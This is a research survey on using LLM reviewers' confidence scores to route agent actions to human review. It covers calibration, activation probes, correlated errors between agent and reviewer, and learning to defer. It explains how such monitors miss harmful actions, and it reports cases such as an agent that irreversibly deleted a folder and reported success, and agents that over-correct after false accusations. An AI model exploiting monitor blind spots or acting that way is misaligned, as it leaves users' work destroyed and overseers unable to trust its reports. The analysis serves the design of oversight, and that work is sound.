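Training can reduce these problems. Ma and colleagues rewarded the answer and the confidence separately, which cut calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching the accuracy of correctness-only training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks when developers teach a model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning. But an operator who rents a reviewer from a provider has to accept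 the provider's choice of training.

### Why a few confident errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer gives 10,000 verdicts and 100 of them are wrong. It assigns a confidence of 0.99 to all the correct verdicts and to 10 of the wrong ones, and 0.80 to the other 90.

By the usual measures, this reviewer is excellent. Its AUROC is 0.95, and in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, withholding answers has almost no downside at that level. A threshold of 0.90 sends ninety actions to a person, all of them real mistakes. The error rate among the remaining 9,910 verdicts is 0.1%, low enough for any limit an operator is likely to set. But the person can find the last ten errors only by checking all 9,910, because nothing in the scores separates those ten from the rest.

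If the ten include approvals to delete a colleague's work, the triage has failed where it was most needed. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether they do, so the sceptics need a reason to expect confident errors on serious cases. They look for one in how models produce confidence and in what happens when the reviewer and the agent make the same mistakes.

### Where the number comes from inside the model

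The cruder version of the sceptics' claim is that a confidence score is just plausible text that the model makes up when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B and also on Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small. They gave the model a question and its own answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. A language model's computation at each token can use only the text up to that point, so whatever it computes at the line break right after the answer cannot depend on the request that follows.

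At that line break, Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token. Adding the typical difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases raised the stated confidence, and subtracting that difference lowered it. The same change one token later had no effect. When they copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed.

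A further test blocked the position that produces the rating from drawing on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking access to the line break changed up to 21%. The model had mostly stored an assessment while processing the answer and retrieved it later.

The stored assessment contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

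Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied why a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy. They had Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B answer every question 50 times and recorded how often each model was right. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a value from the model's activations, to predict that rate. For Qwen, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

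The two probes read almost unrelated directions in the activations. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.04. Either signal can therefore change without the other, though stated confidence and accuracy can still rise and fall together across questions. On the same maths problems, pushing Llama's activations along the confidence direction raised its average stated confidence from 45.3% to 85.8%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 18.2%.

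When the models only rated their confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. The similarity fell as low as −0.63 when one prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. Many reviewers combine tasks in much the same way, since they reason about an action, judge it and state a confidence in a single reply.

### Whether the fault is only in the report

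Miao and Ungar see their result as encouraging because the model's activations contain a usable estimate of its accuracy, which can be used to correct its stated confidence. They read the estimate with the first probe, then adjusted the activations until the stated confidence matched it. Calibration error on maths fell from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral, from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen.

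This is the best reply to the sceptics so far, but it has limits. The probe reads the activations before the model starts to answer, so it estimates how often the model gets such a question right, and its estimate is the same whether a given answer is right or wrong. In a reviewer, it would flag actions that are hard to judge, which is useful, but it could not identify which of two verdicts on equally hard actions was wrong. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and Miao and Ungar tested it only on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and on questions with checkable answers.

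In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence in wrong answers to a small set of components in the middle and later layers of two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured how strongly each model favoured high confidence numbers (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30) on factual questions. They then took wrong answers given with high confidence, replaced each with the correct answer, and kept the cases where the model's confidence dropped. Comparing activations before and after the replacement allowed them to identify the components. Cutting 3,000 of the connections between components, under 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

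A control experiment on Qwen helps explain why a correct answer would lower confidence. Replacing the model's wrong answer with the correct one lowered the preference for high numbers by 8.5 points, but a different wrong answer lowered it by 7.7 and an unrelated phrase by 8.7. These components respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is true.

The control does not show that the whole model is insensitive to whether an answer is correct, because Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. When they analysed cases in which it raised confidence, they found a different circuit, with none of the ten most important components in common.

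Damping the ten main components lowered Llama's calibration error on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.020, and Qwen's from 0.492 to 0.111. The paper gives no AUROC, so it is unclear whether this helps triage. Ordinary recalibration, using a standard correction curve fitted to labelled answers, lowered Llama's error just as far, to 0.008 on held-out questions.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

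If a model is more confident in answers it has committed to, it should give the same answer a lower confidence score when that answer appears to come from someone else. To test this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the user's turn or the model's own turn of a conversation, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

On exam questions, the six open models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than in the user's. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points when the researchers read confidence from token probabilities, 18.1 when the models stated a percentage, and 26.8 when they chose a phrase such as "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, by 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Each question had four options and only one correct answer, so confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the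 average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

In the experiment, the researchers put all four options into the model's turn, including ones it would never have chosen. The bias therefore comes from the answer's place in the conversation and doesn't depend on the model recognizing its own work. A separate reviewer that receives the agent's command as input should mostly avoid this bias, even if both run on the same weights. An agent that judges its own action in the same conversation would be subject to the full effect.

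The separate reviewer still has a problem if it writes "allow" and then says how sure it is, because it is rating an answer in its own turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues improved calibration without retraining by presenting the answer as the user's. For a reviewer, this would mean sending the verdict to a fresh copy of the model as someone else's claim. The study tested only question answering and did not report whether the change improves ranking. One hint that it might is that some wrong answers got up to 60% confidence when presented as the model's own, but near zero when presented as the user's.

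### When the reviewer shares the agent's blind spot

Changing who appears to have written an answer can't help if the reviewer would have made the same mistake. Suppose the agent takes "clean up old branches" to include remote branches, and a reviewer built on the same model reads the request the same way. The reviewer then doesn't detect the ambiguity, so it returns "allow, 0.97".

How much this matters depends on how far the two models' errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same false claims. Applied to harmful actions, let p₁ be the share that the agent takes to be safe, p₂ the share that the reviewer takes to be safe, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both take to be safe is

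p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the agent misjudges 10% of harmful actions and the reviewer misjudges 5%. If their errors are independent, both misjudge the same action in 0.5% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the value Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' text outputs, that rises to 2.1%.

A well-meaning agent proposes a harmful action only when it mistakes the action for a safe one, so the only harmful actions that reach the reviewer are the 10% that the agent misjudged. The reviewer misses about 21% of these (2.1 of the 10 percentage points). An operator who had tested it on a general collection of harmful actions would have expected it to miss 5%.

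Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade the answers of others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it shared, and it tended to overrate models from its own company most.

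Random choice is a low baseline, since exam writers include wrong options that are meant to tempt people. For a reviewer that can only allow or block, agreement on which wrong answer to give is also less relevant, and a more direct measure is how often models are wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time, which is too low for an operator to treat unanimity as near-certainty. Some of those items were hard for people too, and Kohli took the majority of 100 annotators as the correct answer.

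Adding reviewers does not remove errors that all of them share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) assumes that all models fail together on some fraction of cases and err independently on the rest. If that fraction is 2% and each reviewer also misjudges 5% of the other cases, one reviewer is wrong on 6.9% of all cases. Three reviewers are all wrong on 2.01%, and ten on 2.00%.

Choosing a reviewer from another company helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read the judgments of 15 open models from their activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a reviewer's accuracy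 matters more than who made it.

The same experiments show a limit to Miao and Ungar's remedy. Reading activations instead of text cut the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were as correlated as those of the text outputs. If two models have learned the same false belief, a more accurate reading of the reviewer's internal state will still recover that belief.

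Even so, models are not always confident in the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that both models accepted and ranked them by the probes' confidence. On the kinds of claim used to fit the probes, this ranking separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of up to 0.77, so many shared errors did come with some internal doubt. On datasets the probes had not been fitted to, the best results fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. A reviewer's doubts are therefore likely to be least informative when an agent does something unlike the cases its operator has already checked.

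## The case that confidence answers the wrong question

On the third view, escalation should depend on the stakes and on what a person can change, and a reviewer's confidence doesn't measure either. Even if that confidence were perfectly calibrated, an operator couldn't tell from a 1% chance of harm whether to show an action to a person. A two-minute check is justified by a 1% chance of losing two days' work, but not by the same chance of losing a scratch file. The check also doesn't help if the person would approve the action anyway.

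### What a review is worth

Chow's rule compares the cost of a review, c, with the loss L from an unreviewed error. To add the person's reliability, let h be the chance that someone who looks at a harmful action stops it, and let p now be the probability that an action the reviewer has allowed is harmful. A review can be expected to prevent a loss of p × L × h, so it is worthwhile when

p × L × h > c.

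Suppose the branch deletion has a 1% chance of being harmful, the damage would take 1,000 minutes to repair, and a human review takes 2 minutes. If the person stops 90% of harmful actions, the review saves 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 9 minutes on average and is worth doing. If the person stops only 13.6% of them, the review saves 1.36 minutes on average, which is less than the 2 minutes it takes, even though the LLM reviewer's confidence is 0.99 in both cases.

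The next table applies the rule to four invented cases, again with a review that takes 2 minutes.

| Action | Confidence in "allow" | Loss (minutes) | Chance the person stops it | Expected saving (minutes) | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a test file | 0.70 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | No |
| Delete remote branches, shown to someone who knows the repository | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 9 | Yes |
| Delete remote branches, shown to someone who can't tell local from remote | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.136 | 1.36 | No |
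| Drop a table from a production database | 0.999 | 20,000 | 0.9 | 18 | Yes |

The database command is the action most worth reviewing, but it also has the highest confidence. Any single confidence threshold that sends it to a person also sends the test file, which has the lowest confidence and isn't worth reviewing.

The rule assumes that people never stop harmless actions. If a person blocks 2% of them and each block wastes 30 minutes, review adds an average loss of 0.99 × 0.02 × 30 ≈ 0.6 minutes per action. That wouldn't change any decision in the table, but it could change the decision for an action with a smaller expected saving.

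This reasoning is older than language models. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft system that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. Horvitz gave a utility to each of four outcomes (the system acts or doesn't, and the user wants it to or doesn't) and found the probability at which acting and not acting are equally good. The same calculation applied to human review gives a threshold of p = c/(hL). So there is a threshold on probability, but it depends on the stakes and the person. For the branch deletion, it is 0.22% with the first person and 1.5% with the second, and the action's 1% probability lies between them.

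### Stakes and reversibility

To use the rule, the software needs a rough estimate of the loss before the action runs. Whether anyone can undo the action is a useful guide. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world. It then sorts actions by their effect on the world, from those that change nothing, such as reading a file, to those that nobody can feasibly compensate for. *POLAR* (2026) replaces such classes with a graded score, derived from a formal description of how types of action and object relate, so that an operator can inspect an action's score before allowing it.

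*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step limits which corrections are possible later, so the loss from that step includes everything the agent does as a result. If an agent deletes the remote branches and then rebuilds a release without them, the repair has to cover both the deletion and the release.

High stakes can also justify asking the user when the agent's instructions seem clear. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions began with making an archive copy of a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything and reported success, without asking for confirmation or mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. A reviewer that checks whether an action matches the instructions could be highly confident in allowing this one, since the instructions include it. The reasons to ask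 the user are that the loss could be large and that the user could quickly say whether they meant it.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) gives some evidence that stopping irreversible actions works. It studied agents that are falsely accused of mistakes and then damage correct work trying to fix it. One safeguard blocked destructive commands until the agent cited checkable evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. In runs with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, this cut the rate of over-correction from 41.9% to 11.9%. The agents still often confessed to errors they hadn't made, but they did less damage afterwards. A version that blocked destructive commands only when the recent conversation showed signs of such a mistake did about as well, at 10.8%. A signal of error may therefore help choose which irreversible actions to stop, even if it is a poor guide across all actions.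 Because an agent could satisfy either version by citing evidence, the results don't isolate the effect of a person's confirmation.

### Learning when the expert does better

Confidence also doesn't measure how much a human check can change the outcome. Researchers have studied this since before LLM reviewers existed, under the name "learning to defer". Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and can pass cases to a doctor. The model is bad at recognizing melanomas without pigment, so a confidence threshold would pass those cases on. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

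The difference lies in what a model pays for passing a case on during training. In ordinary training with a reject option, each rejected case costs a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues replace the penalty with the loss from the decision-maker's own answer on that case:

total loss = model's loss on the cases it keeps + decision-maker's loss on the cases it passes on.

A model trained this way learns to hand a case to a person when the person would do better, and to keep it otherwise, however hard the case is for the model.

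Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule for cases where all errors are equally bad and consulting the expert carries no penalty. The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on the case. Under this rule, a model that is 70% sure should answer if the expert is right on 60% of such cases, but a model that is 95% sure should defer if the expert is right on 99% of them.

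To learn this rule, Mozannar and Sontag give the model an extra output that means "defer". Their training loss for one example is

−log(probability of the correct label) − [expert was right] × log(probability of "defer"),

where the bracket is 1 if the expert labelled the example correctly and 0 otherwise. Training therefore raises the "defer" output only on examples that the expert got right, and at the optimum its strength relative to the other labels reflects the expert's accuracy on that kind of case. Training the two parts together also lets the model concentrate on cases where the expert is weak.

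The experiment used small images and a simulated expert whose answers followed real crowdworkers' labels. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. A baseline that estimated the model's and the expert's confidence separately, then used whichever was higher, reached 95.1%, and the joint method reached 96.3%. But the joint method sent 48% of the images to the expert, compared with 21% for the baseline, and the experiment included no penalty for using the expert's time. An operator whose staff can check only a few actions a day would have to add one, which the theory allows.

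*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) shows how much dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm can reduce errors in diagnosing a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, the algorithm alone about 4%, and the best division of cases between them about 3.5%. To divide the cases, the paper ranks them by the difference between the expected human error and the expected algorithmic error. Part of the gain came from doctors using the time the algorithm saved them to give second opinions on other images.

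The same logic applies to escalation to a stronger model. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove that a system should call the second model when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the cost of the call. A threshold on the first model's confidence can go wrong when the second model is a specialist that does well only on some inputs, or when the correct answer is so unclear that neither model can do better than chance. The request to "clean up old branches" may be an example of the second problem. If nothing in the repository shows whether the user meant the remote branches, a stronger model can't find out either, but the user knows. The value of asking then depends on whom the system asks. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews later work that extends learning to defer to settings with several experts whose costs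 vary from case to case.

### The same risk with different remedies

Learning to defer needs examples of what the expert would have decided. A researcher can get these for a photograph by asking the expert, but can't know what would have happened if someone had stepped in halfway through an agent's task unless someone did. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, got around this by replaying agents. They recorded a run, reconstructed it up to a chosen step, and checked that the replay matched the original at every step so far. From that same state, they ran each available option to the end: let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit.

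Lin and colleagues ran most of their experiments in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with two small open models as agents. A success scored 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, minus 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 per step. In one illustration, two states have the same 0.82 risk of failure. The system should hand the task over in the first, because the expert can rescue it, and quit in the second, because nobody can complete it any more. The measure they favour is intervention value, here the gain in expected score from a handoff, which differs between the two states even though the risk of failure is the same.

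Better calibration doesn't solve this problem. As with Shen's small models, a correction that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change what a threshold can select, and two states that both score 0.82 will still have equal scores after the correction. In the ALFWorld data, among states with a failure score above 0.7, the best option was a handoff in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of state were mixed together along the scale. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a standard correction curve to the agent's stated confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on it did not improve. Calibration still matters if a system puts p directly into the review formula.

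The main experiment changed only what the monitor learned to predict, and kept its inputs, learning method and type of decision rule fixed. Zhang and colleagues measured regret, which is how far the chosen option's score falls below that of the best available option, averaged over states. They ran the comparison on a main set of 26 runs and again at evenly spaced steps in 8 other runs. The last row uses a different decision rule because there are two predictions to compare.

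| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret, main set | Regret, evenly spaced steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Score if the agent continues | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Intervention value | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Score if the expert takes over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both scores | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Regret fell from 0.51 to 0.09 when the training label changed from failure to the score after a handoff. Intervention value did slightly worse as a single number because the system could also quit, and the difference between two outcomes doesn't show whether both are bad.

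Poorly placed thresholds may explain a good part of the failure score's gap in this comparison. In the main set, the system chose its thresholds on only 4 to 20 examples per run. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose them using the test outcomes, the failure score's regret fell to 0.275. That was still worse than the 0.229 for a single number trained on handoff outcomes, whose thresholds were set without using the test outcomes.

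An online test on 300 new ALFWorld tasks then let the system's decisions shape what happened next, with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, taking over after a handoff. A system triggered by the risk of failure handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of each option handed over only 35%, and 45% succeeded. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate. In net score, which counts a failure as heavily as a success, the controller averaged 0.020 and the failure-triggered system −0.146. However, quitting every task after one step would have scored −0.010, and the test doesn't separate the benefit of better handoffs from that of better decisions to quit.

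The gains were much smaller on two reasoning benchmarks, where the intervention was to have the same model work out its answer again. This rarely helps, so a monitor can't reduce regret much by choosing the right moment for it. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, which asks questions that need facts from several documents. The HotpotQA difference could be due to chance.

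No person took part in any of these experiments. The expert was ALFWorld's built-in planner in the offline tests and a stronger model in the online test. Both took over the task and finished it, whereas a person reviewing an agent's action often only approves or refuses it. The monitors also predicted whether a whole task would fail, not whether a reviewer's verdict on one action was wrong. The experiments are good evidence that a risk score can omit information that a decision needs, but they don't show how much human review would gain from adding it. Collecting such evidence for people would be slow, and the replay method works only where the researcher can restore the earlier state, which is impossible once an agent has emailed a real customer.

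### When stepping in makes things worse

The review formula treats an unnecessary check as a waste of time, but an unnecessary intervention in the middle of an agent's task can also ruin work that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether an agent's run would fail, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. On HotpotQA, this cut the MiniMax-M2.1 agent's success rate from 64% to 38% and left the GLM-4.7 agent's unchanged at 70%.

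To explain the difference, Vasudev and colleagues count two effects. Let p now be the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate changes by pr − (1 − p)d, so interventions help only when

p > d/(r + d).

In a pilot on ALFWorld, the critic rescued about 12% of failing runs and spoiled about 56% of successful ones, so using it would improve overall success only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a small improvement, and the full test found one. If the agent had failed only half the time, the same rates would have lowered its success by 22 percentage points. A person's refusal also interrupts an agent, but both rates could be quite different when a user explains what they wanted.

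In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which helping an agent is most useful. They took 1,864 recorded runs from three benchmarks and tried each of four kinds of help separately at every step before the last. They ran each of these versions to the end, about 82,000 in all. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty together identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But within a failing run, each measure's ranking of the steps was almost unrelated to how much helping at each step improved the result. For one kind of help, the best measure had a median rank correlation of only 0.15.

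Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured outcomes and limited how often it could disturb successful runs. It beat the strongest of five methods triggered by uncertainty in 11 of 12 settings, by 2.9 percentage points on average. Its only inputs were the uncertainty measures and the step number. So confidence can be useful evidence about where help is worthwhile, if the system learns from outcomes how to use it.

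### When confidence is a fair substitute

Defenders of a confidence threshold can accept the review formula but argue that the terms other than p often vary little. If every action in a queue has about the same L, h and c, ranking actions by p × L × h gives nearly the same order as ranking them by p, so the action with the lowest confidence in "allow" is the one most worth checking.

The literature on deferral supports this reply. Madras and colleagues prove that their method reduces to ordinary training with a fixed penalty when the decision-maker has the same expected loss on every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a confidence threshold is optimal when the second model's error rate is constant, and more generally whenever the first model's confidence ranks cases in the same order as the gain from calling the second. *Calibration Is Not Control* also includes a variant of its reasoning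 tests in which Zhang and colleagues made intervention always succeed but deducted 0.1 from the score for it. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −0.5, so if the agent's probability of failure is p, letting it continue is worth 1 − 1.5p on average, while intervening is worth 0.9. It is therefore best to intervene when p exceeds 1/15, and the system needs only that probability to decide.

Confidence can help even when these conditions hold only roughly. Raghu and colleagues found that sending doctors the retinal images on which the algorithm was least certain beat full automation, although also estimating the doctors' errors worked better. To estimate h for each kind of action, an operator needs records of people reviewing harmful actions, and most teams will have few of those. A bad estimate of h could do more damage than treating it as constant.

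We can combine the two views by sorting actions into classes with similar stakes and setting a confidence threshold for each class. If a review takes 2 minutes and the person stops 90% of harmful actions, an action with a possible loss of 20 minutes needs a review when its probability of harm exceeds 11%. This corresponds to a confidence in "allow" below 0.89. The threshold rises to 0.998 for a possible loss of 1,000 minutes and to 0.9999 for 20,000 minutes.

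The higher figures are hard to verify. To show with 90% certainty that harm is rare enough to meet the 1,000-minute threshold, an operator would need about 1,035 checked approvals above that threshold, none of them harmful. The 20,000-minute threshold would require about 20,700. An operator can collect enough checked verdicts to use confidence to decide which routine, reversible actions need review. But few operators could show that any confidence score is high enough to skip review of the most damaging actions, so they have to select those for review by the kind of action, provided that the reviewer has a real chance of stopping the harm.

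## Which way of reading confidence finds the reviewer's mistakes

An operator who wants to use the reviewer's confidence to decide which routine actions a person checks has to choose how to read it. The operator can ask the reviewer to state a number, use the probability of the verdict token, have the reviewer judge the same action several times, fit a probe to its activations, ask several different reviewers, or let the reviewer answer "unsure".

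| Method | Procedure | Access needed | Cost per verdict | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | The reviewer writes "allow, 0.92" | Text | One call | Most numbers sit near the top of the scale |
| Token probability | Software compares the probabilities of "allow" and "block" | Token probabilities | One call | Close to 1 once written reasoning has settled the verdict |
| Repeated samples | The reviewer judges the action ten times, and nine "allow" verdicts give 0.90 | Text | About ten calls | The reviewer repeats the same mistake |
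| Probe | A formula fitted to past verdicts turns activations into a probability | Activations and checked verdicts | One call and a small calculation | Less reliable on new kinds of case |
| Several reviewers | Different models judge the action, and software or another model combines their verdicts | Text | One call per model | The models share mistakes |
| "Unsure" verdict | The reviewer may answer "unsure" instead of "allow" or "block" | Text | One call | The reviewer rarely uses it |

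Many interfaces to frontier models don't return token probabilities, and only someone who runs the model can read its activations. An operator who uses a reviewer through an API may therefore have to choose among the four methods that need only the reviewer's text output.

### Early methods and a direct comparison

Three early papers introduced or tested most of the basic methods. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to the word "true" as its confidence. Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) found that, in models trained on human preferences, the confidence levels that models stated as numbers were better calibrated than token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that these stated levels were still too high.

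Later work compared these methods on the same model and added ranking to the measures. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, tested them on Llama 3 8B with questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Method | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.369 | 0.592 |
| Stated number after written reasoning | 0.307 | 0.638 |
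| Stated number after listing several candidate answers | 0.161 | 0.667 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |

The plain stated number and the probability of the answer's tokens have similar calibration errors, but the token probability separates right answers from wrong ones much better. An operator who sets the threshold from checked verdicts should therefore prefer the token probability here, even though stated numbers did better in the 2023 result.

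*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B, also on TriviaQA. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701, and a probe reached 0.805.

### The differences shrink when models judge

The results differ when a model judges another model's work. Radharapu and colleagues measured AUROC for seven judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other contains a subtle error.

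| Method | Average AUROC | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum token probability | 0.53 | 0.44–0.64 |
| Stated number | 0.60 | 0.47–0.69 |
| Disagreement in meaning across samples | 0.61 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Probe | 0.62 | 0.52–0.71 |

Token probability did little better than guessing, and the other three methods had similar scores. The two tests used different models, so the task may not explain the whole change. It plausibly explains some of it, because trivia questions mostly test recall, and an unfamiliar question affects many signals at once. A judge that overlooks a subtle error, however, may process the pair just as it processes one it understands, which leaves little for any method to detect. For judging tasks like these, if a reviewer's stated confidence ranks badly, reading its confidence another way is unlikely to fix the problem.

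The written reasoning before a verdict can also make token probability a worse measure of confidence. If the reviewer's reasoning about the branch deletion ends with "the user asked for this, so it is fine", the next verdict token will almost certainly be "allow", whatever doubts appeared earlier. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) use this to explain why a model they trained to reason gave its answers high probabilities. On HotpotQA's multi-document questions, those probabilities had a calibration error of 0.36 but still ranked answers with an AUROC of 0.72. Inflated probabilities can therefore still rank answers usefully, but an operator has to check whether they do.

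One way around the problem is to test how easily an argument changes the verdict. In *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024) have the judge write an argument for each possible verdict, then measure the probability of every verdict after each argument. Suppose "allow" has a probability of 0.98 after the argument for allowing and 0.90 after the argument for blocking. The average is 0.94, so with a threshold of 0.80, the method labels the verdict low-uncertainty. If the second probability is 0.10 instead, the average is 0.54, neither verdict reaches the threshold, and a person should check the action.

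Wagner and colleagues tested their method on five datasets with three open models. Judgments labeled low-uncertainty matched human ratings more often than the others did, but the researchers searched for the best-performing threshold, which may make the method look better than it is. The method also needs n + n² model calls for n possible verdicts, or six calls for a reviewer that can only allow or block. Although it is called a "black-box" method, it needs token probabilities, as do the simulated annotators of Jung and colleagues.

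### Overconfident judges and votes among them

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures how far judges' confidence exceeds their accuracy. It tests fourteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 350 JudgeBench pairs. It reads confidence as a stated number, as agreement across ten samples, and as the probability of the verdict token. It reports token probability for only eight of the models, which do not include Claude, Gemini or o3-mini.

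| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

(The accuracies come from the runs with stated confidence.)

For nine of the fourteen models, asking for a verdict ten times gave a higher calibration error than asking for a confidence number. Half of GPT-4o's verdicts were wrong, so its error with ten samples would have been 0.50 if it had given the same verdict all ten times on every pair. Its actual error was close to that, at 0.47. Repeated sampling detects mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, and GPT-4o's mistakes mostly did not vary.

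Several judges scored far below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two answers. Mistral Nemo scored lowest, at 20%. Tian and colleagues don't explain these scores, so the exact calibration errors of the weaker judges deserve little weight. Tian and colleagues also don't report AUROC, so their results can't show which kind of confidence best identifies mistakes.

The proposed remedy is an ensemble with a "fuser", a model that reads the other judges' verdicts, confidence scores and explanations, then gives its own verdict and confidence. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3 alone and 80.0% for a simple majority vote. Calibration error was 0.064, compared with 0.118 for Qwen3 alone and 0.108 for the majority vote. The Qwen3 fuser overruled the majority 46 times and was right 34 times, for a net gain of 22 correct verdicts out of 350 over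 the majority vote.

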